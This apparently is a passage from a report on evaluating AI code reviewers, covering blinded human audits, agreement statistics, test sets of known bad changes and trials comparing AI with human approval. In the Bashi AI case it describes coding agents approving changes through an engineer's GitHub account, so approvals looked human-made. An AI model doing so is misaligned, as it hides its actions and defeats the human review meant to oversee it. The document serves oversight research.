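People who review without seeing the AI's verdict also need more time than ordinary review allows. Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, people were leaving 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had left on pull requests in early 2024. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the visible tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed this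 fault in 28 of 71 tasks, spending an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of that difference may be the time it took to fix the fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a team can't rely on its reviewers' confidence to decide which changes need another look.

The checkers should read approved and declined changes in random order, without knowing how many of each there are. If they know the AI approved everything they are reading, they will soon expect to find nothing wrong. In the worked audit, mixing declined changes with approved ones raises the share of bad changes from 3 percent to about 9 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that people's attention fades quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure,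 but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Clearing a change should also take as much effort as flagging it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If flagging a change requires writing a paragraph but clearing it takes one click, a tired checker will clear it. Asking checkers who clear a change to write a sentence or two on what they tested would make the effort more even.

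The team also needs a rule about checkers' use of AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers use AI during review mainly to understand pull requests, write comments and decide where to look. Without a rule, a checker might get help from the same model that approved the change. The simplest rule is to forbid AI assistance until the checker has recorded a judgment.

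The judgments should all be final before anyone matches them to the AI's verdicts. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) took this precaution when classifying review comments on instruction files for coding agents, adding each reviewer's identity, human or AI, only after the labels were frozen.

### Making sure that a person did the review

A judgment recorded under a person's name may not be that person's own. *Who Approved This?* describes a case at Bashi AI, a startup whose technical lead, Adam Manji, ran many Claude Code sessions through his own GitHub account. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main branch, not counting automatic dependency updates. Every change had passed its required check and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted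 through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of those approvals as an ordinary approval by Manji.

Manji made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which. A person may therefore have looked at some of the 71 approved changes. In 57 of the 71 cases, there were also signs that an agent had worked on the change, so an agent may have both written and approved it while the record showed two people.

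The other 192 merges rested on approvals from the accounts of two engineers. One of them reported that review agents read the edits, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides whether to approve, but may not notice a fault that the agents missed. Bashi AI's engineering team has only three people, and other companies may work differently. But Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

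For a held-out review, checkers should enter their judgments through accounts that no agent can use. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and reserving approval credentials for people. He also suggests occasionally asking reviewers what they read and what they left to tools. An auditor could ask each checker the same questions at the end of a batch.

### Two readers and a third

The two people who judge each change, and the third who settles disputes, should all work without knowing the AI's verdict.

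Having two people review independently can work very well when the question is narrow. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two PhD students in security separately judged whether each of 50 findings matched a known vulnerability, without seeing an AI judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50, and the AI judge agreed with them on 48. Matching a finding to a known vulnerability is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar change contains any fault.

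The third reader can't help with a fault that both the others missed. If each reader independently catches 70 percent of bad changes, both will miss the same 9 percent. But some faults are hard for everyone. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants who fixed the hidden fault ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. If each reader catches 95 percent of the easier half and 45 percent of the harder half, the average is still 70 percent, but both will miss the same 15 percent or so of all bad changes.

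### Why 98 percent agreement can mean nothing

Suppose an AI and a human checker each judge the same 100 changes. Each flags one change, but not the same one.

| | Checker clears | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| AI approves | 98 | 1 |
| AI declines | 1 | 0 |

They agree on 98 percent of the changes, although neither flagged anything that the other did. Two reviewers who each flagged one change in 100 at random would agree just as often. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

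kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By chance, both would clear a change 0.99 × 0.99 of the time and both would flag it 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, so they would agree 98.02 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9802) ÷ 0.0198, or about −0.01. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. For a figure like Rewind's 99 percent, which covers only changes the AI approved, kappa is exactly zero however good the AI is.

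The same thing happens with ratings. Tufano and colleagues asked two experienced developers to rate each issue's severity on a three-point scale. The developers gave opposite ratings to only 5 percent of the issues, but their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was just 0.315.

Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common bad changes are. Take two readers who each catch 70 percent of bad changes and clear 98 percent of good ones, and who make their mistakes independently:

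| Share of changes that are bad | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 0.52 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.18 |

The readers are equally good in both rows, but on the easy queue their kappa makes them look much worse and their raw agreement makes them look better. A team should publish the four counts so that others can calculate whichever measure they need.

The evaluation should also report how often human reviewers agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses this baseline to interpret how often AI judges agree with labels pooled from several people. But pooling removes some individual mistakes, so agreement with pooled labels shouldn't be compared directly with agreement between two people. If two people are each right 90 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, they will agree only 82 percent of the time. An AI that is also right 90 percent of the time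 would match perfect pooled labels 90 percent of the time, and would wrongly seem better than the people. A fairer test scores the AI and one of the reviewers against labels that other people produced.

### Correcting for the checkers' mistakes

Suppose checkers flag 3 percent of the AI's approvals. They catch 70 percent of bad changes and clear 98 percent of good ones. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which can estimate prevalence from an AI's verdicts, also works for human judgments:

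true share = (share flagged + pass rate − 1) ÷ (catch rate + pass rate − 1)

Both rates here describe the checkers. The estimated share of bad approvals is 0.01 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5 percent, half of what the checkers reported. Of 1,000 approvals, about 15 are bad, and the checkers find ten of them. They also wrongly flag about 20 of the 985 good ones, so two-thirds of their flags are false alarms.

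The answer depends heavily on the 98 percent:

| Share of good changes that checkers clear | Estimated share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0% |
| 97.5% | 0.7% |
| 98% | 1.5% |
| 98.5% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 4.3% |

The catch rate affects the estimate less. The estimate would be 2.1 percent if the checkers caught only 50 percent of bad changes, and 1.1 percent if they caught 90 percent.

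Few teams can measure the pass rate precisely enough for this correction. If a team gives its checkers 200 changes it knows to be good and they flag four, the estimated pass rate is 98 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 95 to 99.2 percent. The wrong-approval share could then be anywhere from zero to 3.2 percent, even if the 3 percent figure for flagged approvals had no sampling error.

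It's better to remove the false alarms than to estimate how many there are. Each flag includes a specific claim about what goes wrong, so a third person can try to reproduce the fault. If this eliminates all 20 false alarms, ten confirmed faults remain in 1,000 approvals. Dividing that 1 percent by the 70 percent catch rate gives an estimated 1.4 percent of approvals with faults. If the third person misses two false alarms, the estimate rises only to 1.7 percent. This is a good reason to have someone examine every flag, including those on which both readers agree.

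The team can estimate each reader's catch rate from the overlap between its two readers. If each has ten confirmed faults and seven are the same, each reader caught seven of the other's ten, or 70 percent. The estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 7, or about 14 faults, of which the readers found 13 between them. But this method overstates the catch rate when some faults are hard for everyone to find, because both readers will miss them.

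### The cost in hours

The worked audit covered 550 changes. At 20 minutes per reading, two full readings would take about 370 hours, plus time to prepare clean copies and settle disputes. Twenty minutes may be too little for larger changes. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers took 42 minutes on average to review a program of 75 to 528 lines from scratch. At that pace, the two readings would take 770 hours.

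A faster plan is to have one person read every change, which takes 183 hours. A second person then reads the changes that the first one flagged, plus a random sample of those the first one cleared. If the first reader flags 60 changes and the team adds 100 of the other 490, the second reading takes another 53 hours. The total is about 240 hours, a third less than two full readings. Each fault found in the sample of 100 represents about five faults among the 490 cleared changes. The second reader should get all 160 changes in random order, without knowing which ones the first reader flagged.

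A team with less time than this should usually read more changes once rather than fewer changes twice. Wrong approvals are so rare that a larger sample improves the estimate more than a second opinion on the same changes. The team should still read some changes twice to estimate its catch rate.

### When checkers should use AI

Blinding makes people's judgments independent of the AI's, but people may still miss many faults. In the experiments by Tufano, Spadini and Dissanayake and their colleagues, people working without an AI's review typically found about half of the planted faults or fewer. Even the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment found only 57 percent. Missing half of the faults may be unacceptable in an audit of payment or authentication code, and in that case it makes sense to give the checkers AI tools.

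Checkers should use AI tools only after the blind reading. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research showing that people rely less on an AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation, and Tufano and colleagues likewise advise using an AI's review only after a manual one. Once a checker has recorded a judgment, the team can show them a second AI's findings and let them add any fault that someone can reproduce. The second AI should be a different model from the AI reviewer, since the same model is likely to miss the same faults.

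AI tools can also produce many false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested AI auditors on faulty code that had already passed its visible tests. A single reading caught 10.7 percent of the faulty cases. Eight readings together caught 30 percent, but also flagged 16 percent of the correct code. Twenty readings across three model families caught 48 percent and flagged 36 percent of the correct code. At the rates for twenty readings, 1,000 approvals with 15 bad changes would produce about seven real catches and 355 false alarms. Checking all the flagged changes, at ten minutes each, would take a person about 60 hours.

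*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) shows the same trade-off in its tests of several models as reviewers of scientific code. The selected model had the highest catch rate, finding 46 of 47 planted defects, but it also rejected 40 of 69 defect-free changes. Someone who relied on such a model to check approvals would greatly overstate how many were wrong, so a person needs to confirm every finding.

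The team should publish the results of the blind and assisted readings separately. Suppose blind checkers find ten bad changes among 1,000 approvals. A second AI then finds seven, including four that the checkers had already found, for a total of 13. Because the checkers found four of the AI's seven, their catch rate seems to have been nearer 57 percent than the 70 percent implied by the overlap between two people. This estimate is rough because it is based on only seven bad changes. But a person and an AI are less likely than two people to miss the same bad changes, so their overlap may be the better guide to how much the blind reading missed.

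## Testing the reviewer on changes known to be bad

A random audit estimates the catch rate poorly because it finds few bad changes. Suppose 2 percent of a team's changes are bad and its AI reviewer catches 60 percent of them. People who check 1,000 changes at random will find about 20 bad ones, even if they miss none. If the AI declined 12 of those, the 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 39 to 78 percent. To find 200 bad changes, the team would have to check about 10,000, which would take more than 3,300 hours at 20 minutes each.

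An enriched test set starts from changes the team already knows are bad. If the AI declines 120 of 200 such changes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of bad changes it declines narrows to 53–67 percent. At the $0.73 per review that Rewind pays, reviewing all 200 costs about $146, so most of the expense is in finding and confirming the bad changes.

The set needs good changes too, or a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The good changes should resemble the bad ones in features like size, or a model could guess from size alone which ones have problems. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines 500 pull requests that needed changes with 500 clean ones chosen to have similar sizes and numbers of commits.

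Good changes picked this way won't resemble those in the live queue, but the team can estimate the live pass rate from the approval rate. If the AI approves 95.9 percent of live changes, and 2 percent of live changes are bad, it passes between 95.8 percent of the good ones (if it approves every bad change) and 97.9 percent (if it catches them all). The team can't get the catch rate from its dashboard, so most of the effort should go into the bad changes.

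### Replaying past failures

A team can collect the changes that caused its incidents and reverts, restore the repository to the version that reviewers saw, and run the AI reviewer without telling it that anything is wrong. Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft built CRBugBench, a collection of pull requests with known bugs. They deleted all later history from each repository and restricted internet access so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. The test should use the same model, instructions and effort setting as the live reviewer.

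Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a replay on the company's own code. It estimates that Claude would have caught "roughly a third" of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents if it had reviewed every change. It doesn't give the number of bugs, so the precision of the estimate is unknown. If Claude caught 10 out of 30, the 95 percent interval is 19 to 51 percent, and if it caught 100 out of 300, the interval is 28 to 39 percent. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which matters because a reviewer that objected to a third of all changes at random would catch about a third of the bugs too.

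People had missed all of these bugs, so they may be unusually hard to spot. CRBugBench gives a rough measure of the difference in difficulty, because half of its 1,000 open-source tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge and half contain one that people found only afterward. In its first five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6 percent of the bugs caught before the merge but 64.2 percent of those found afterward.

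Whether this bias matters depends on how the team will use the AI. Suppose human reviewers catch 60 of 100 bad changes, and the AI catches 13 of the 40 they miss. If the team adds the AI to human review, together they catch 73. If the AI replaces the human reviewers, the total also depends on how many of the other 60 it catches, which an incident replay doesn't measure. If it catches 45 of them, its total is 58, slightly fewer than the human reviewers caught. If it catches 55, its total is 68. A team that plans to let the AI approve changes alone should therefore also test it on changes that human reviewers sent back because of a specific fault, using the version from before the author fixed the fault.

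Past incidents may also be easier to catch in one respect, because they mostly involve serious faults. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of an agent detecting a bug were almost twice as high for severe bugs as for minor ones, after adjusting for other differences. *CR-Bench* (2026) also found that all four agents it tested caught severe defects at a higher rate than less severe ones.

Whether an AI reviewer catches a known bug can depend on the context it receives. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from March 2026. A change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing the reasoning on every turn, which made Claude forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic replayed the review, Opus 4.7 found the bug after receiving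 the other repositories it needed for complete context, while Opus 4.6 did not. By then, the investigators knew where the bug was and which repositories mattered. A replay meant to estimate live performance should give the AI only what it would have had at the time of the original review.

Replays become less useful as a measure once the AI is approving changes. If the AI catches 90 of 100 bad changes and the other ten cause incidents, a test set built from those incidents contains only the AI's own misses, and the AI's measured catch rate will be close to zero. The set is still useful for improving the reviewer. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise the score. Some incidents should stay out of this tuning so the team can measure the reviewer on faults it wasn't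 tuned to catch.

The code under review may also have changed since the replayed incidents. Anthropic's engineers wrote the code that caused those incidents, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Claude may find its own mistakes easier or harder to spot than an engineer's.

### Inserting defects on purpose

Low-risk changes are the ones an AI approves most often, but they rarely cause incidents, so a replay will contain few of them. A team can fill the gap by adding faults to good changes. At the online shop, someone might alter the phone number on a help page, or remove the part of the rounding fix that handles refunds. The team then knows exactly what is wrong, and it can run the AI on both the original and the altered version. It should leave out any fault that the automated tests detect, since those tests would have blocked the change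 anyway.

Inserted faults tend to be too easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared them with real bugs in hardware designs, which engineers write in code much like software. For each of 42 designs, twelve AI models reviewed one version with a real bug made by a language model and one with a single inserted fault, such as a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 inserted ones, so a test with only inserted faults would have understated the miss rate by about a factor of three. They wrongly rejected the correct design about equally often, 22 percent of the time in the real-bug condition and 21 percent in the inserted-fault condition. A swapped operator is easier to notice than a real bug in code that a model generated to look right.

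Reversing a later fix is another common way to create a bad change. If the fix added a permission check, the reversed version deletes the check and does nothing else. The developer who originally forgot the check probably did so in a large new feature, where the omission was harder to notice. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* that most security benchmarks derive their changes from later fixes. They instead collected 265 original changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine major systems, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight leading models caught between 32.5 and 78.1 percent of the vulnerabilities.

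More realistic faults come from coding agents' own failed attempts. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. All of them passed the project's usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run the code, reviewed every patch at three effort settings. Opus at high effort agreed best with the labels, catching 30 of the 55 wrong patches and approving 33 of the 35 correct ones. At low effort, Opus caught only 18 of the wrong patches. In some low-effort reviews it gave its verdict without reasoning first, and it approved all of those patches.

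A team can build a similar set from its own code by having an agent redo old tasks many times, keeping the attempts that pass CI, and having people find the wrong ones. If agents write most of the team's changes, the faults will resemble those the AI reviewer sees each day.

### Public benchmarks

Public test sets are the easiest source of bad changes, but a model may have been trained on the code, the bug report and the fix. Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 changes from two private repositories at one large company, which no model could have trained on. Performance was up to 25.5 percent lower than on the open-source changes. Prior exposure to the open-source code is one possible reason, but the private bugs were also harder to spot. Only 23 percent were visible in the edits, compared with 46 percent of the open-source bugs, and that difference explained about a fifth of the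 gap.

Remembering the fix doesn't always help a reviewer. Shen and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the text of each Django bug report and asked it to write the official fix. For 38 of 67 reports, it reproduced every changed line that the report didn't already contain. In the reviews where memory of the fix seemed decisive, Opus accepted 71 percent of wrong patches, compared with 46 percent in the other reviews. It may have approved patches because they looked like the fix it remembered, though the patches in those reviews may also have been harder to judge.

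Mistakes in the answer key can matter as much as memory. Before *RTLReviewBench* corrected its simulation tests, most models seemed to miss 30 to 50 percent of one type of bug, largely because of an error in the tests. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels and changed 11. For 32 of the 55 patches still labeled wrong, the failed test may check something that wasn't requested in the bug report, so some of the approvals they counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

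A team that rechecks its answer key should recheck every label, because correcting only those that differ from the AI's verdicts would overstate the AI's accuracy.

### Scoring comments and scoring verdicts

Many benchmarks score a reviewer's comments, but an approval system acts on the reviewer's verdict. An AI reviewer can name a fault, rate it minor and approve the change. It can also reject a bad change because of a confusing variable name and miss the real fault.

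Scores based on comments also tend to favor long reviews. In CRBugBench, the best agent's first comment named the bug in 48 percent of the tasks where people had caught it before the merge, and its first ten comments included the bug in 86 percent. Since every task contains a bug, extra comments don't lower the agent's score, and the benchmark can't provide a pass rate. Zeng and colleagues include clean pull requests and count any comment on one as a false alarm, but a reviewer may suggest an improvement and still approve. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) labels one defect in each of its 174 changes and notes that a change may contain others. A reviewer that finds only an unlabelled defect gets no credit for detecting a bug.

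Anthropic's review tool shows that commenting on a change can be very different from declining it. At its launch in March 2026, the tool commented on changes but didn't approve them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the tool had findings on 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31 percent of those with fewer than 50. If a team treated any finding as a decline, the tool would approve only 16 percent of the larger pull requests. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't count bugs the tool missed.

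The wording of the request can affect the verdict too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions and found that they raised fewer false alarms when asked only for a verdict than when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Verdicts can also vary by chance. Of 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, 28 became approvals when the same reviewer tried again.

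| Source | Test set | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 55 wrong and 35 correct patches by coding agents | Verdict | Opus 5.5 at high effort: catch rate 55%, pass rate 94% |
| *RTLReviewBench* | 42 hardware designs, each with a correct version and a real bug | Verdict | Twelve models together: catch rate 94%, pass rate 78% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 500 pull requests that needed changes, 500 clean | Comments | GPT-5 named 36% of all problems and 65% of functional ones |
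| Yang and colleagues (CRBugBench) | 1,000 open-source pull requests with a known bug | First five comments | Opus 5 named 72% of the bugs |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | 265 changes that introduced vulnerabilities | Findings | Eight models named 32.5 to 78.1% |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other because both the faults and the reviewers differ. A team should run its complete approval policy, including any severity threshold, on its own test set and record whether the AI declined each bad change and whether it named the right fault. Unless the AI names the right fault, the person who receives the declined change may see nothing wrong and approve it.

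### When one model writes and reviews the code

An AI that misunderstands a requirement while writing code may misunderstand it in the same way while reviewing that code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 percent of whom said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

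paddo argues that models repeat their own mistakes. When he had models redo real changes from his codebase, Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, and a Gemini model passed them every time. On another change, models from every company failed. This is evidence about writing code, though, and a model may notice a mistake in review that it keeps making as an author.

His review log is more directly relevant. It contains the 51 second-model reviews described earlier, 29 of which (57 percent) found a serious bug after Claude had already reviewed the change. The log counts reviews, and a buggy change gets more of them, so this doesn't show that 57 percent of the changes Claude passes contain serious bugs. One large pull request was reviewed repeatedly because each round found more refund bugs. If nine of ten changes are fine and get one review each, while the tenth gets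 12 reviews that each find a serious bug, then 12 of the 21 reviews, also 57 percent, find a serious bug, although only one change in ten has any.

The 51 reviews are also a small part of the 597 second-model reports in the log, because paddo could not match the others to an earlier Claude review of the same change. Claude decided which of the second model's findings were real and rejected about a quarter of them. If Claude has a blind spot, it may also have rejected some real bugs.

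The log also doesn't show what a second review by Claude would have found. Zeng and colleagues had one model review the same pull requests five times, and only 27 of the known problems turned up in all five runs. When they combined ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, its catch rate rose from 14 to 30 percent. Another Claude review might therefore have found some of paddo's 44 serious bugs. But verdicts may vary less than comments. When Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat 20 reviews, it gave the same verdict every time.

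A small experiment gives some reason to doubt that a second model helps much. In each run in *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), one model wrote a patch for one of 12 GitHub issues, a model from a different company reviewed it, and the first model decided what to do about the comments. In the 40 runs that finished, the review never changed whether the patch passed the hidden tests. The reviewers may have missed the faults, or the models that wrote the patches may have dismissed correct objections. Twelve issues are also too few to rule out a useful effect.

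A team can measure a shared blind spot by having two models each write changes and each review all of them. In this invented example, each model has written 100 changes that people confirmed as bad:

| | Caught by model A | Caught by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes written by A | 50 | 65 |
| Bad changes written by B | 70 | 60 |

Model B catches more of A's bad changes than A does, but that could just mean B is a better reviewer. In the full table, the two models together catch 135 of 200 bad changes when reviewing each other's work and 110 of 200 when reviewing their own, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Each model appears equally often as author and reviewer in both totals, so differences in reviewing skill or in how hard the faults are to catch can't explain the gap.

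### From test results to live approvals

A team can predict the AI's live results by combining the catch rate and pass rate from its test set with the share of live changes that are bad. Suppose that share is 2 percent, the catch rate is 60 percent and the pass rate is 97 percent. Of 10,000 live changes, 200 would be bad and 9,800 would be good.

- The AI declines 120 of the bad changes and approves 80.
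- It approves 9,506 of the good changes and declines 294.
- It therefore approves 9,586 changes, of which 80, or 0.8 percent, are bad.

The same reviewer gets very different results in other queues:

| Bad changes in the queue | Wrong-approval share | Share of declined changes that are good | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 91% | 96.8% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 71% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 31% | 93.3% |
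| 50% | 29% | 5% | 78.5% |

The last row shows what a team would see on a test set where half the changes are bad. Reporting its 29 percent as the live wrong-approval share would make the AI look dangerous, and reporting its 5 percent would hide how often the AI will bother people about good changes.

The 78.5 percent accuracy doesn't predict accuracy in live use either. When half the changes in a test set are bad, accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the pass rate. When only 2 percent are bad, as in a live queue, accuracy depends almost entirely on the pass rate. A reviewer with the two rates swapped, catching 97 percent of bad changes and approving 60 percent of good ones, would also score 78.5 percent on the test, but only 61 percent of its verdicts in that queue would be correct. Teams should publish the catch rate and pass rate separately, and state the share of bad changes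 behind any figure for live use.

Shen and colleagues made this conversion for Opus 5.5 at high effort. If half of the patches were wrong, 67.5 percent of those it accepted would be correct. If 16.7 percent were wrong, which is their estimate for patches that pass Django's usual tests, 91.2 percent of accepted patches would be correct, compared with 83.3 percent without review. If 2 percent were wrong, the same rates imply that about 1 percent of approvals would be wrong, so the reviewer would remove roughly half of the bad changes. As faulty code becomes rarer, a larger share of rejections are false alarms. For the short functions in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 12 percent of rejections would be of correct code if 30 percent of the functions were faulty, and 35 percent if 10 percent were. If 2 percent were faulty, the figure would be about 74 percent.

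The prevalence of bad changes has to come from a random audit, and it's often the least certain part of the calculation. In the example with 2 percent prevalence, a catch rate between 53 and 67 percent gives a wrong-approval share of 0.7 to 1.0 percent. If the prevalence is instead between 1 and 4 percent, the share ranges from 0.4 to 1.7 percent.

The conversion also assumes that the bad changes in the test are like the live ones. If they differ, the AI's catch rate may differ too, a problem known as spectrum bias. Suppose half of the faults in the test are wrong calculations, of which the AI catches 80 percent, and half are missed requirements, of which it catches 40 percent. Its catch rate is 60 percent. If an audit shows that missed requirements make up three-quarters of the bad changes in the live queue, the expected catch rate there is 50 percent. Differences between types of fault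 can be large. In *CR-Bench*, none of the four agents caught any of the memory-related bugs, which usually become visible only when the program runs.

Auditing a random sample of the AI's approvals checks the whole calculation. If the team predicts 8 wrong approvals in 1,000 from the test but finds 25 in the audit, the faults in the test set are probably easier to catch than the real ones, or more of the live changes are bad than the team assumed.

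## Comparing AI with human reviewers and widening what AI may approve

A team needs to compare an AI with human reviewers before letting the AI approve more. An AI that is wrong in 1 percent of its approvals is doing well if people would have wrongly approved 2 percent of the same changes, but poorly if they would have wrongly approved 0.5 percent. The table ranks four ways to make the comparison, starting with the strongest.

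| Design | What it can show | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and a person review the same changes | Which reviewer catches more faults, on any kind of change | Neither sees the other's verdict, and people review as they normally would |
| Random assignment to AI or human approval within a risk group | How replacing human approval affects faults, incidents and speed | The way one change is approved doesn't affect the others |
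| Comparing changes just either side of a routing threshold | The same effects, but only near the threshold | Changes on the two sides differ only in who approves them |
| Statistical adjustment of past data | An estimate of the same effects, where both AI and people approved similar changes | The records include everything that influenced both the choice of approver and the outcome |

### Reviewing the same changes

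In a paired comparison, the AI and a person each judge every change, so neither can benefit from an easier queue. Checkers who know neither verdict decide which changes were bad. The AI's verdicts come from shadow running.

Suppose the checkers identify 200 bad changes:

| | Person catches | Person misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI catches | 100 | 40 |
| AI misses | 20 | 40 |

The AI caught 70 percent of the 200 bad changes and the person caught 60 percent. The 95 percent interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 2.5 to 17.5 points. If each reviewer had worked on separate changes, the team would have needed about 310 bad changes for each to get the same precision. The table also shows that the two together caught 160 of the 200, which helps a team decide whether to add the AI alongside people or replace them with it.

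People may read more carefully when they know they are being tested, so the fairest human data come from ordinary reviews. In these, reviewers often comment on a fault, wait for the author to fix it, and then approve. The team should count that as a catch even though the reviewer never formally rejected the change.

A paired result can also mislead if the bad changes come from human reviews. On CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues report that people caught 50 percent of the bugs, the best agent caught 71.9 percent, and the two together caught 82.1 percent. But the human figure is 50 percent only because the benchmark contains equal numbers of bugs that reviewers caught and bugs that they missed. The agent caught 79.6 percent of the first kind and 64.2 percent of the second. At those rates, on a team whose reviewers catch 80 percent of the bugs that ever come to light, the agent would catch 76.5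 percent, fewer than the reviewers.

The benchmark is more useful for comparing kinds of bug. People did better than the agents on maintainability problems and worse on severe bugs and reliability faults. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT raised only 10 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised on the same pull requests, but that about 40 percent of its additional issues were meaningful. A single catch rate for each reviewer would hide differences like these.

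### Assigning changes at random

Pairing can't show whether authors become careless once an AI approves their work, or how many more faults reach users. To measure these effects, a team can have a program randomly assign half of the changes in a risk group to the AI and the other half to a person. The two halves will have about the same mix of easy and difficult changes, even if nobody recorded what made them easy or difficult.

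When the AI declines a change and passes it to a person, the team should still count that change in the AI's half. Suppose the AI gets 1,000 changes and approves 850, including eight bad ones. People handle the other 150, which are harder, and let nine bad ones through. In the human half, 15 of 1,000 merged changes are bad. If the team compared only the AI's own approvals with the human half, the share of bad changes would be 0.9 percent for the AI and 1.5 percent for people, even though the AI's half let through 17 bad changes in total and the human half let through 15.

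The team must also decide whether to randomise by change or by author. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a Meta tool that can do either. Randomising by change exposes each author to both conditions and gives more precise results. But authors who don't know which approver they will get have little chance to adapt to the AI, so a team that wants to measure adaptation should randomise by author. In either design, human reviewers may do better because they have fewer changes to review, which would make human approval look stronger than it was before the trial.

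The biggest problem with a trial is that bad changes are rare. A trial needs about 11,700 changes in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in reverts from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Vercel's largest repository gets 400 or so pull requests a week, so this would take more than a year there, even if every one were included. If people check the changes instead of counting reverts, detecting a rise in bad changes from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300 changes in each half, or roughly 1,500 hours of reading in total. Most teams should therefore start with a paired comparison.

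### Meta's trial on its riskiest diffs

Meta has shown that a company can randomise its review policy across thousands of risky changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week trial on 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5 percent, excluding configuration changes. Each diff's ID number determined its group. The 7,981 diffs in the control group had the usual review. For the other 7,813, Meta's system assigned an additional human reviewer. If the author tried to land the diff while it was still high-risk, and neither that person nor another highly recommended reviewer had approved it, the system showed a dialog box for entering a reason. The author could give one and land the diff anyway.

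| Outcome | Difference with the additional reviewer |
|---|---|
| Diffs abandoned | +13.1% |
| Diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Comments | +6.2% |
| Versions of each diff | +4.9% |
| Rejections | No clear difference |
| Time from publishing to landing | +0.45% |

These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates. A 13 percent increase in abandoned diffs could mean a rise from 5 to 5.7 percent or from 20 to 22.6 percent.

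The trial didn't measure faults or incidents. The abandoned diffs may have been dangerous changes or useful ones. The fall in risk scores is promising, but the score is a model's prediction, and an author may be able to lower it without making the code safer. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that some reviewers worked on diffs in both groups, so the treatment may have affected the control diffs too. The trial also can't separate the effect of the additional reviewer from that of the dialog box.

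The treatment added human review to risky changes, so the trial provides no evidence about removing it. A second trial, on 5,372 diffs from the riskiest 2.5 percent, compared two methods of choosing the extra reviewer. The reviewers chosen by the new method commented 9.9 percent more and accepted 7.8 percent more diffs. Meta counted both as improvements, but a reviewer who accepts more diffs may be more lenient.

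### Randomised trials of AI review

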